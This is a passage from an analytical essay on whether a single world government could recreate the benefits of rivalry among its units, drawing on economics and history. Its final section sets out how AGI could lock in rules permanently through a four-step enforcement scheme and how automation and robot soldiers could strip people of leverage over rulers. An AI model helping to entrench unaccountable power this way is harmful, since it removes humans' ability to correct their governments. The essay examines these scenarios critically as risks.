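| Makes up every difference | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Rewards dishonest courts by mistake | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | −0.33 |

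The full equation has a second term for changes inside the units. If every unit's courts become 0.2 points less honest in each round, average honesty still rises by 0.13 points when the centre lets the results stand, but falls by 0.2 when it compensates for every difference. Selection in this sense need not destroy anything, because copying also counts as selection when fitness is measured by how many governments adopt a practice.

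### Playing at markets

Economists argued for decades about whether a single authority could imitate rivalry. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. He argued that without markets, machines and materials would have no prices, so nobody could tell whether a steel mill was worth building. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 with "market socialism", in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*.

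Lange's board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus until it found the right prices by trial and error. Managers would take these prices as given, produce as cheaply as they could, and expand output until the cost of one more item equalled its price. If nothing else changed, this would give the same result as a competitive market.

Friedrich Hayek answered Lange in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*. He argued that prices set by a board would change late and would not reflect local differences. His objection about newcomers matters most for designed diversity. In a market, someone who thinks of a cheaper method can start a business at his own risk and undercut the existing firms. Under Lange's scheme, he would first have to persuade the board to lower the price, so his idea "cannot be proved by experiment until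 he has convinced" the officials. A province that needs a licence to depart from national policy must likewise persuade officials before it can test its idea.

Hayek also argued that officials would have to decide whether a manager whose venture failed had done as well as possible, so managers would care more about being able to justify a decision than about being right. H. D. Dickinson, a British economist with a scheme much like Lange's, worried that managers with no money of their own at risk would gamble, and he proposed bonuses to restrain them. Hayek expected them to be too timid, because somebody else would decide afterwards whether a risk had been reasonable. He thought it "pure illusion" to expect full competition unless the people who make decisions bear the consequences of their mistakes.

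Mises, in *Human Action*, mocked the idea of asking people "to play market as children play war". Socialists had pointed out that salaried managers already run large companies on behalf of shareholders, and they saw no reason why the same managers would work less well for the state. Mises replied that investors, not managers, decide which industries grow, and that they risk their own wealth in doing so. When they choose badly, he wrote in *Socialism*, control of capital passes to people who judge risks better. If a state lent money to the highest bidder, the bidders would have nothing to lose, and the most reckless would promise the most.

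For units of government, this suggests that a governor's fear of failure matters less than whether anybody outside the centre can move people or money away from a failing unit. A sponsor that funds whichever governors promise the best results will attract optimists and liars. The comparison with firms is limited, though, because financial accounts record a firm's losses but not a province's cruelty to its prisoners. Lange thought bureaucracy was a greater danger to socialism than the problem of economic calculation, and he doubted that large private corporations escaped bureaucracy either.

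In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that competition is worth having only where nobody knows the outcome beforehand, just as holding a race would be absurd if everyone knew who would win. He concluded that nobody can check how well competition has worked in a particular case, because that would require knowing what there was to discover. He thought the only available evidence is that societies that use competition do better than those that do not. A singleton could compare competitive units with regulated ones inside its territory, but it would have no other society to compare its supreme institutions with.

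### Why the centre rescues failures

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe a firm that expects the state to cover its losses. He had in mind the state firms of planned economies, like those in East Germany that bargained for subsidies when they overspent. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares it with other commitment problems in economics.

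Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 how a sensible lender can end up in this position. Suppose a province asks the centre for 10 to build a port. A good port will repay 12, but a bad one will repay nothing unless the centre spends another 10, after which it will repay 15. The centre would refuse to fund a bad port if it could recognise one in advance, because it would be spending 20 to get back 15. But it can't, and once it has spent the first 10, it does better to spend another 10 and get back 15 than to stop. A governor who wants a port whatever it costs can predict this, so he applies even if he knows his port is a bad one.

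Dewatripont and Maskin found that dividing the money among several lenders could solve the problem. If the first lender cannot afford the second payment, and others do not trust its account of the project, nobody rescues the bad port. A governor who expects this will not propose the port. A singleton has more money than anyone else in its world, so its threat to let a unit fail would be especially hard to make credible.

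Rescue also weakens selection. Kornai and Ágnes Matits studied the accounts of Hungarian state firms in the 1980s and found that, after taxes and subsidies, the profit a firm kept depended little on the profit it earned. The firms differed a good deal in efficiency, but this had little effect on which of them grew.

A central government can sometimes refuse to rescue its units. Eight American states and the territory of Florida defaulted on their debts in the early 1840s, and Congress refused to take over the debts. Many states then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions. Refusing was easier because many of the creditors were British. A centre can also rescue a unit's people without protecting those who misgoverned them. Any decent centre would feed a province whose government had ruined the harvest, but it could still let that government fall.

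### Hanson on drift

Robin Hanson's essay *Our Big Oops* applies similar reasoning to whole cultures. He compares cultural evolution to driving a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see the bends in time and the steering works. A culture stays suited to its surroundings only if variety and selection are strong enough to keep up with changes in those surroundings and with changes in the culture itself that happen for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson calls the second kind of change "cultural drift".

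In Hanson's account, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and neighbours quickly replaced any that war, famine or disease had weakened. Nation states then forced these cultures to merge into a few hundred, and the world's elites now mostly share one. Wealth and peace keep even badly adapted cultures alive, while their environment is changing faster. Hanson told Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that the world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, down from about a thousand.

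Hanson's best evidence comes from firms. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he argued that company cultures usually get worse with age, although managers have a lot of money at stake and can dismiss almost anyone, and that industries improve mainly because better firms replace worse ones. If he is right, high stakes are not enough. Even if a centre made its governors terrified of failure, every unit might still decline unless better units could displace worse ones. Hanson's own plan to pay people to found new cultures has the same weakness, because subsidies add variety but also keep failing cultures going.

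His picture of the past is harder to accept. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected reports of how often small societies in New Guinea had died out, and found rates from about 2 to 31 per cent of groups per generation. They estimated that a single useful trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such extinctions. That is slow even for a world of constant small wars, and it suggests that selection among peasant cultures left many bad customs in place.

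Survival is also a doubtful measure of merit. According to *Our Big Oops*, selection among cultures now works mainly through differences in fertility, and the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, double in number about every twenty years. At that rate, the Amish would grow from about 400,000 today to about 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three, if none left. Hanson expects such groups to discard open intellectual inquiry, the part of present culture he values most.

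### Europe's many states

The historical case for rivalry rests largely on Europe. David Hume wrote in 1742 that nothing favours learning more than a number of neighbouring independent states connected by trade and policy, partly because foreigners do not share local loyalties. The French were devoted to Descartes until critics elsewhere in Europe found the weak points in his philosophy, and Newton's theory faced its harshest scrutiny outside England. Hume thought that in China, one language, one law and the authority of Confucius discouraged people from disputing accepted opinion. He knew little about China, whose scholars had argued over Confucius for centuries, but his point about shared errors does not depend on that example.

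In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones argued that mountains and forests kept Europe's fertile regions apart and made it hard for any ruler to conquer them all. With Europe divided, a king who drove out skilled people strengthened his neighbours. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685, perhaps 200,000 French Protestants left, though he kept his throne for another thirty years. The economist Erik Hornung found that more than a century later, textile workshops were more productive in the Prussian towns where more of these refugees had settled.

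Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), doubts that political division was enough by itself. Scholars in rival states also wrote to one another and read the same books, so a thinker whose government banned his work could publish it abroad and still reach readers at home. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division was essential to its later growth. Nobody rebuilt an empire of Roman size in Europe, while new dynasties repeatedly reunited China.

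The Ming court ended China's great ocean expeditions in the 1430s, and no other Chinese government could continue them. In divided Europe, Christopher Columbus could take his plan to Castile after Portugal turned it down in the 1480s. The Portuguese king's advisers were right, since Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. But the voyage Castile backed led to a continent that neither he nor the advisers had expected, with catastrophic results for most of the people who lived there.

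Critics have strong objections to the thesis. India and South-East Asia were divided for much of their history but did not industrialise first. Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before sustained growth began. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argued that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until roughly 1750, and that England then pulled ahead because it had accessible coal and American colonies. Later estimates suggest that China fell behind before 1750, but they do not establish why. Since the Industrial Revolution began only once, historians cannot separate the effects of division from those of Europe's other distinctive features.

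The thesis is more convincing about the survival of unpopular ideas than about economic growth. A singleton could give scholars a common language and a fast postal service. Each of its units could also shelter people from the governments of the others, but nobody would have shelter from the singleton itself.

### What the test rewards

The most direct reply is that war rewards fighting power, so a just state may lose. On this view, war, a test nobody chose, won't necessarily expose the errors most worth correcting. In the terms of Price's equation, justice spreads through war only if it correlates with military strength. Poland, for example, corrected an error in May 1791, when its new constitution abolished the veto that had let any member of parliament block decisions. Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795, before the reform could strengthen Poland, its neighbours had divided up the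 whole country.

MacAskill makes a more general version of this reply. In a passage quoted by Overcoming Bias, he predicts that unrestrained cultural evolution would favour ideologies whose followers had the most military power and wanted to eliminate their competitors. He suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Hanson replies that competition may make values converge eventually, but that a central body able to regulate it would make them converge much sooner. Unrestrained competition and central regulation are both real dangers, and either could end in a singleton.

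Defenders of rivalry can point out that military strength often depends on decent government, because armies need taxes and willing soldiers. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won about three-quarters of their wars since 1815, though other scholars dispute how they chose and classified the wars. Even if their figures are right, relying on war to show that elections are useful does great harm.

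### Who pays for failure

In practice, subjects suffer most of the harm when their rulers fail. During the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), several million people died in the Holy Roman Empire, mostly from disease and hunger. Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europe's major rulers fought so often partly because others bore the burden, and that before 1789 they seldom lost their thrones when defeated. North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, while a far richer rival governed the other half of the peninsula. Kim Jong Il ruled until he died in 2011, and his son succeeded him.

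These cases count against the claim that rulers reliably suffer for their failures. Whether they do depends heavily on domestic institutions. Chamberlain fell in 1940 because Parliament could refuse to support him, although it took a foreign war to turn Parliament against him. A centre could expose the governors of its units to the same risk by letting voters dismiss them, but it would have much less reason to accept that risk itself.

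Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) raises doubts about whether rivalry between states still selects much. Of 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, she counts 66 that died, 50 of them by violence. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable, which suggests that even before 1945 a state's survival depended a good deal on its location, however well its rulers governed. Violent state death has been rare since 1945, and Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States did much to uphold. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Russia's attempt to subdue Ukraine since 2022 shows that the norm can fail, but Ukraine's survival has depended heavily on foreign help, so its fate is a poor measure of its institutions.

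Jeffrey Herbst argued in 1990 that because African rulers had secure borders and did not fear conquest, they had little need to build the tax systems and administrations that war had forced on Europe's kings. The norm against conquest has saved many lives, but it may also have preserved some very weak governments.

Fazal's findings show that the existing world already lacks much of what, on this argument, a singleton would lose, though they do not refute the general argument about stakes. Regimes and policies can still fail when states survive. East Germany's government fell while the state still existed, after many of its citizens had left, and China's leaders copied their richer neighbours without any threat of conquest. A singleton would also lose these milder pressures, which make up most of the stakes that remain in rivalry between states.

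### Selecting on purpose

A designer could also select directly for welfare, without war. Price's equation is the same whether an enemy, an emigrant or an official determines which units grow. Breeders select deliberately, and their results can be kinder than those of competition. The poultry geneticist William Muir kept hens in crowded cages, where many pecked one another to death. He bred from the families whose cages did best as groups, rather than from the individual hens that laid best. Yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to about 9 per cent in the fourth. A centre could likewise expand the units whose residents lived longest and said they were most content.

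According to this reply, selection can be useful without rivals whom the centre does not control. That holds where people agree on what a good result is and can measure it. But Muir decided what purpose the hens served, and he could not have learned by selecting among cages that he ought not to keep hens in them. The centre likewise sets the measure of welfare by which its units are judged. If officials leave something out of the measure because they don't think it matters, selection will not restore it, and units may sacrifice it to improve their scores.

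The argument about shared errors therefore still holds after all of these replies, but it also counts against rivalry, because independent states have often committed the same wrong. Slavery was legal in competing states for thousands of years, and competition did little to end it. Independence did offer the chance that somebody would break the pattern without asking permission. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, exploited a war between France, Spain and Britain, and in 1804 founded Haiti, which abolished slavery for good. No slaveholding power would have allowed this, and rival states did not reward Haiti for it. The United States refused to recognise Haiti until 1862, and in 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs in compensation for the former slaveholders.

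## Substitutes for rivalry: movement, comparison, promotion and internal markets

A centre can let its units suffer the consequences of failure instead of sparing them. Several national governments have done this by arranging for local officials to lose people, money or their posts when they do badly. Researchers have studied four of these arrangements closely enough to show what makes failure matter to officials and how officials get round the rules.

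| Arrangement | What failure costs | Who judges | How officials can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | The unit loses workers and taxpayers | People deciding where to live | Stop people leaving, or encourage only the critics to go |
| Comparison | The unit loses money, or its leaders lose votes | A regulator or the voters | Misreport costs, or agree that nobody will try hard |
| Promotion | The official's career stalls | Superiors | Falsify figures and court patrons |
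| Internal markets | A hospital or school loses income | Patients, parents or the agencies that buy for them | Cut whatever buyers cannot see |

### Moving away

The standard model of competition between local governments comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956). Charles Tiebout, an American economist, argued that people reveal how much they value parks, police and other public goods by choosing where to live. A government cannot learn this simply by asking, because people who expect to pay for what they request have a reason to understate what they want.

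He made seven assumptions. People move freely, know what every community offers, and have many communities to choose from. They live on dividends, so they need not stay near a job. No community's services help or harm its neighbours. Each community has an ideal size, which depends on something fixed, such as the length of its beach, and tries to gain or shed residents to reach that size.

Suppose lifeguards win higher wages. Taxes rise in every town with a beach, and some residents who care little for swimming move inland. The country ends up with fewer lifeguards, although no town has changed its policy. Governments in Tiebout's model keep a fixed mix of taxes and services and do not "adapt to" their residents. Those whose mix suits enough people fill up, and Tiebout describes them as "adopted by" the economic system.

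The model includes selection among towns, but nobody in it loses a job when a town empties. Movement corrects a bad government only if its officials lose something they want to keep, such as revenue, when people leave.

*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* argues from a survey of over 500 households that not all residents need to be well informed, because a well-informed minority of movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone, as careful shoppers do in other markets. But a town can please that minority with good schools and still neglect tenants who never compare towns.

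The economist James Buchanan thought that mobility caused inefficiency, according to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's 'A Pure Theory of Local Public Expenditures'*. If ten households share a road that costs 100, for example, each pays 10. When one leaves, the others pay about 11.1 each, but the departing household has no reason to consider that increase. The higher bill may drive out another household, and so on until only those who cannot afford to move remain.

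Leaving can also weaken protest. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked why Nigeria's state railway ran so badly despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the lorries contributed to the problem by taking away the customers who would have complained most. The railway could manage without their money because the treasury covered its losses. Similarly, the parents who care most about schooling may be the first to take their children out of a bad state school.

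Hirschman also noticed that competition can hide failure. If three badly run towns each lose 500 unhappy residents a year and gain 500 from the other two, no town shrinks and no mayor sees a reason to change. Some rulers encourage critics to leave. East Germany shot people for crossing its border, but in 1976 it refused to let the dissident singer Wolf Biermann back in after a concert in Cologne. Hirschman thought that leaving can weaken protest, but that a credible threat to leave can make officials listen.

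### Did governments improve to attract or keep people?

Women's suffrage in the American West looks like a case of governments competing for residents, since some of Wyoming's legislators hoped in 1869 that the vote would attract women. In 1870 the western states and territories had an average of 330 men per 100 women among people aged 15 to 49, compared with 95 in the Northeast. In *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, Braun and Kvasnicka (2010) found that each additional man per 100 women raised a state or territory's chance of adopting women's suffrage in a given year by almost 4 per cent, after allowing for differences in wealth, religion, industry, schooling and region. In 1910 the West still had 150 men per 100 women, while the Midwest had 112. On this estimate, that gap alone would have made a western state about four times as likely as a midwestern one to give women the vote in a given year.

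However, Braun and Kvasnicka think the main reason the American West gave women the vote first was that men gave up less power where there were fewer women. They think the hope of attracting women can explain only the earliest cases, because the West kept its lead for more than forty years. If they are right, competition for residents played a small part in the reform. Their result also suggests that a centre will grant autonomy most readily to small units, and refuse it to units large enough to use it against the centre.

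The Great Migration, the movement of Black Americans out of the Jim Crow South, is a larger test of what happens when a government's subjects leave. Many landowners first tried to stop workers from leaving. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, white planters controlled many of the Red Cross camps that housed displaced Black workers. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes how the Red Cross arranged to return refugees to plantation owners who applied for them, and how the National Guard whipped 21 Black workers for trying to escape from one camp. Many families left anyway. Because they had lost workers, landowners in flooded counties turned to machinery faster over the following years than landowners in similar counties nearby, but the departures did not change who could vote.

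Elsewhere, the fear of losing workers seems to have reduced violence. The boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, entered Texas in 1892 and spread across the South over the next thirty years. Its path depended mostly on wind and distance, which makes its arrival a natural experiment. Feigenbaum, Mazumder and Smith (2020), in *When Coercive Economies Fail*, found that Black residents left the cotton counties it reached. Lynchings fell by about 0.04 a year in an average county, roughly the average rate for the whole sample. The estimate shrinks by more than half if cotton counties were already following a different trend. Feigenbaum and colleagues argue that planters had more reason to restrain violence once their workers were more ready to leave.

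But coercion also took other forms. Feigenbaum and colleagues cite Muller and Schrage's *The Political Economy of Incarceration in the Cotton South, 1910–1925*, which found that Black imprisonment rose as the weevil reached Georgia's counties. Elections in the affected counties also generally became less competitive, and their members of Congress opposed civil rights more strongly.

By the late 1950s, more Black residents had registered to vote in the counties the weevil had hit hardest, and in the 1960s those counties had about 10 per cent fewer civil rights protests. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the figures on lynching because they do not follow the same counties before and after. The lower number of protests fits Hirschman's worry that exit weakens protest, but Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that people may also have had less to protest about.

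Migration out of the South raised the wages of Black workers who stayed, according to *The Great Migration's Impact on Southern Inequality*, a preliminary draft by Chapel and Hung (2024). They ranked counties by how many people left the South from them between 1910 and 1940. Each one-percentile rise in this ranking increased average Black weekly wages in 1940 by an estimated 1.3 per cent, with no clear effect on white wages. Those who left were more literate than those who stayed, which gives some support to the fear of Black leaders such as Booker T. Washington that migration would cost Southern communities the people they needed.

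Black migrants had more political influence in the places they moved to than in the places they left. *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences* (2021) finds that Black migration between 1940 and 1970 increased support for the Democratic Party and civil rights activism in northern and western counties.

### Comparing units with one another

A centre can also penalise officials who do worse than their peers. A local monopoly, such as a water company, has little reason to cut costs if a regulator sets its price to cover them. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed that each firm's price should depend on the costs of similar firms.

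Suppose three firms have costs of 10, 8 and 6, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other two. The payments are 7, 8 and 9, so the first firm loses 3, the second breaks even and the third gains 3. If the first firm cuts its costs from 10 to 9, it still receives 7 and keeps the whole saving. If all three firms have costs of 6, each receives 6, and the public pays 18 in total instead of 24.

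A centre could finance its provinces' hospitals or courts in the same way. Shleifer points to a similar scheme in Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of diagnosis. Leemore Dafny showed in 2005 that when Medicare raised its payments for some diagnoses, hospitals recorded more patients under them, which let them profit without becoming more efficient.

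Fair comparison is harder when units differ. A mountain province must spend more on roads than a flat one, however well it is run. Shleifer's scheme can allow for differences that the regulator can observe, but someone must decide which differences count, and every province will argue that its own should.

Firms can also collude. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, modelled two identical firms that meet repeatedly, and found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. To see why a reward might be needed, suppose two provinces each spend 6 on a service but report 10, and the centre pays each what the other reports. Each keeps 4 a year. A province that reports honestly still receives 10 that year, so it gains nothing by exposing the lie, and it loses 4 a year once the other province stops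 lying too. If it values each year at 0.8 times the year before, those lost profits are worth 16 to it, so only a reward above 16 would make it tell the truth.

Collusion is harder among hundreds of units than between two, but larger numbers do not help with a mistake that every unit makes. If every province uses the same wasteful method and spends 10, each receives 10 and none loses anything.

Voters, rather than a regulator, can make the comparison. In a 1995 study of American governors between 1960 and 1988, Timothy Besley and Anne Case found that voters tended to remove governors who raised taxes, but were more forgiving if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. Governors who could run again tended to follow their neighbours' tax changes, while governors in their last permitted term did not. This is good evidence that governors responded to the comparison because their re-election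 depended on it. If they had matched their neighbours only to keep businesses from leaving, those in their last term would have had the same reason to do so.

Taxes are unusually easy to compare, though, and voters who judge their leaders against those of neighbouring states may excuse a tax increase if every state in the region raises taxes at the same time. For comparison to work, voters also need honest figures from other units and the power to remove their own leaders, a power East Germans lacked.

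### Promoting the successful

China's Communist Party controls local officials' careers, which gives them a personal stake in how their areas perform. Because there are far fewer senior posts than junior ones, some economists describe the system as a promotion tournament. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that between 1979 and 1995, provincial leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in a single year.

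By contrast, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no sign that the Party rewarded growth with higher rank when they estimated the rank of every member of its Central Committee between 1982 and 2002. Education, ties to top leaders and success in collecting revenue for the government all helped members rise.

The two studies measured different things, since many Central Committee members never ran a province, and a leader can move to a better post without rising much in the Party. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim suggested in 2015 that growth and connections both matter. In their data, growth helped provincial leaders win promotion mainly if they had once worked with a member of the top leadership. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found in 2018 that economic performance counted for more in the promotion of county leaders than of provincial ones.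 If so, results matter less to officials' careers as they approach the centre, where their mistakes would do the most harm.

Officials can improve the figures they report without improving what the figures measure. For years China's provinces reported outputs that added up to more than the national total, and in 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that local governments there had faked their revenue figures. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a programme that set each province a ceiling for accidental deaths, and found that reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings, which suggests manipulation.

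A tournament also gives officials a reason to hold one another back. If only one of three governors can win promotion, each gains as much from a rival's failure as from his own success. That may be why leaders who compete for the same posts copy each other slightly less.

Even an honest promotion tournament rewards only what superiors value, and what they value can change. After 2013, for example, innovation stopped helping officials' careers. Promotion therefore gives officials a lot to gain or lose but encourages almost no independent judgement. A governor who suspects that the centre's whole policy is wrong has more to lose by saying so than by failing along with everyone else.

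### Markets inside a public service

England has twice tried competition within a single public service. The National Health Service (NHS) is mostly tax-funded and free to patients. In 1991 the government divided the NHS into buyers and sellers. Local health authorities and some family doctors bought treatment from hospitals, which negotiated their prices and could lose contracts to one another. Buyers could see prices and waiting times but knew little about the quality of hospitals' care.

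Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) compared hospitals that had many competitors with hospitals that had few. During the years of competition, hospitals with more rivals had shorter waiting times but higher death rates among patients admitted with heart attacks. They probably paid for visible improvements by cutting care that buyers could not see.

From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose between several hospitals, and the government fixed the price of each treatment. Zack Cooper and colleagues (2011) found that heart attack deaths then fell faster where hospitals faced more competition. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper (2013) also found lower mortality, along with shorter stays and no increase in spending.

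When the government fixes the price of an operation, hospitals can attract patients by improving care but not by charging less. Suppose the government pays £5,000 for an operation that costs the hospital £4,000. A hospital that spends £50,000 on better nursing and attracts 60 more patients earns an extra £60,000 from them and comes out £10,000 ahead. If prices are negotiable, a buyer who knows nothing about the nursing may choose a hospital that has sacked nurses and charges £4,800. But fixed prices encourage better care only if patients or their doctors have some idea of quality, and if the price is high enough. At £3,900, the hospital would lose money on every patient it attracted.

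Critics of the later studies note that people having heart attacks go where the ambulance takes them, so the results cannot directly reflect patients' choices. Defenders reply that heart attack deaths are a useful sign of how well a hospital is run, because it cannot turn away the sickest patients to improve its figures. Matthew Skellern later found that competition had reduced patients' health gains from planned operations, such as hip replacements. The two reforms also differed in more than their prices, because by 2006 the NHS had a fast-growing budget and published much more information. The contrast between the reforms is strong evidence that hospitals respond to what they stand to gain or lose, but it does not show that fixed prices alone saved lives.

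Governments were also reluctant to let hospitals fail. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2015) found more hospitals in areas with closely contested parliamentary seats, because ministers avoided closing hospitals where they needed votes. This had an accidental benefit, since hospitals with more rivals nearby were better managed. But hospitals in these areas also had less reason to fear closure. Parliament could end the competition altogether, and in 2022 it repealed much of the law that had supported competition.

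### Stakes for the centre

All four arrangements can give units something to gain or lose. Movement and comparison by voters come closest to answering the complaint that a sponsor controls the judges, because residents can reach a verdict the centre dislikes. Under promotion, the centre does all the judging. In an internal market, patients do some of it, but the centre writes the rules and decides which units may go bankrupt.

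None of these substitutes alone gives the centre anything to lose. A family that leaves a badly run province still pays taxes to the same supreme government, and the centre can blame a governor when a policy it imposed fails. The Great Migration put pressure on Congress because the migrants gained a vote in national elections. Elections also made ministers hesitate to close English hospitals.

A centre might expose itself to comparison by letting units run services that it also runs. The economist Albert Breton argued in *Competitive Governments* (1996) that different levels of government compete for the support of the same citizens. If provincial courts were faster and fairer than central ones, people could see the difference without looking abroad. The comparison would threaten central officials only if citizens could then move the work and its budget to the provinces, or vote those officials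 out. Functions that only the centre performed, such as commanding the army, could not be compared in this way.

The units could also have the power to dismiss the centre's leaders. In August 1400 four of the seven princes who elected the German king deposed Wenceslaus, complaining that he had neglected the realm, and chose one of themselves to replace him. Wenceslaus never accepted the decision, but he did not regain the throne. The princes had their own lands, revenues and soldiers, whereas the units of a singleton would probably have no soldiers. They would need a centre that obeyed a vote to replace its leaders even when it could ignore the vote.

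## How rule through AI would change the problem

Even a supreme central government may obey a vote against its leaders if soldiers and officials refuse to help it cheat. Advanced AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials. Depending on whose orders it followed, it might enforce the vote without fail or make the vote pointless. Writers on AI also expect it to weaken the units' bargaining power and to give everyone similar advice. Their claims about permanent rules and lost bargaining power rest on argument because nobody has built the systems they describe, but researchers have begun to measure how similar the advice is.

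### Rules that outlast the rulers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that it could let an institution pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past institutions changed because their founders died, their successors read the rules differently, or rebels and foreign enemies overthrew them. AGI might remove each of these causes. MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

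1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets the AGI run the government, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that working versions, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

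MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Copies make accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose there are ten, each has a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, the risks are independent, and the AGI replaces lost copies annually. The chance of losing all ten is then 1 in 10²⁰ in any year, and about one in a hundred trillion over a million years. But copying gives no protection against a mistake in the original. If training leaves the AGI with a slightly wrong understanding of the constitution, every copy will share the error, and checking copies against the original won't reveal it.

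Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays relied on the idea of lock-in, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he called it one of their weakest points and described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later supplied much of the missing detail, though their conclusion still depends on somebody giving an AGI the right goals.

The same four steps could protect a charter of autonomy. A singleton could entrust the charter to an AGI that its leaders could not retrain, so the units would no longer depend on the scruples of future rulers. However, the protection would depend on what the charter said. Hong Kong's Basic Law let Beijing's Standing Committee interpret it, and a perfectly loyal AGI would have enforced that clause along with the promises of autonomy. An AGI that enforced the United States Constitution as its framers understood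 it would have returned every escaped slave it could find. The crowd that freed Joshua Glover, an escaped slave, from a Milwaukee jail could not have done so if machines had guarded it, and the slave states had enough votes to block an amendment protecting people like him.

A time limit on a charter would reduce the danger of locking in a mistake. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open, which fits his aim of viatopia. A charter might lapse after thirty years unless the units renewed it. If it lapsed, the AGI would stop enforcing it, and whoever held power then would strongly influence what replaced it.

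Leaders could make their rule permanent without having the means to do so at the start. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a case where the leaders of a world government can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, the leaders have a 35 per cent chance of keeping power through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the chance is 81 per cent after ten stages and hardly falls afterwards.

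Leaders might lower the risk of rebellion by shaping what their subjects want. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and he thinks people could probably choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need surveillance if nobody wanted to rebel. Such subjects would also never use a right to leave, like Nozick's contented slaves.

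MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future might be. This is a personal judgement that nobody can test.

### When the centre no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. States have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill all these roles better or more cheaply, that need disappears, and human influence over the economy, culture and government shrinks.

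Automation reduces L, the loss that a unit under a singleton can impose on a centre that breaks its promises. Suppose a province's dockers handle goods worth 100 a month to the centre. Without automation, a strike costs the centre 100 a month. If machines can immediately take over 95 of that, the strike costs 5, even if the dockers are as united as ever.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing, but the Party found other commanders. A government with robot soldiers would not need to find replacements for commanders who refused.

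Oil is probably the closest thing to a measured test, because it gives a government revenue without much work from its people. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that since about 1980 autocracies with a lot of oil had been less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Even the richest oil states need people to police them, so neither result shows what full automation would do.

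In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios treat technology as though it developed largely by itself, with feedback that only increases the danger. He argues that real societies would notice what was happening, divide into rival camps and fight over AI, and that these conflicts could slow or reverse the trend. The objection is persuasive for the years when strikes and mutinies still work, but weaker for later years, when rulers may no longer depend on labour or military service that people could withhold. Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, so his case has no more quantitative support than the one he criticises.

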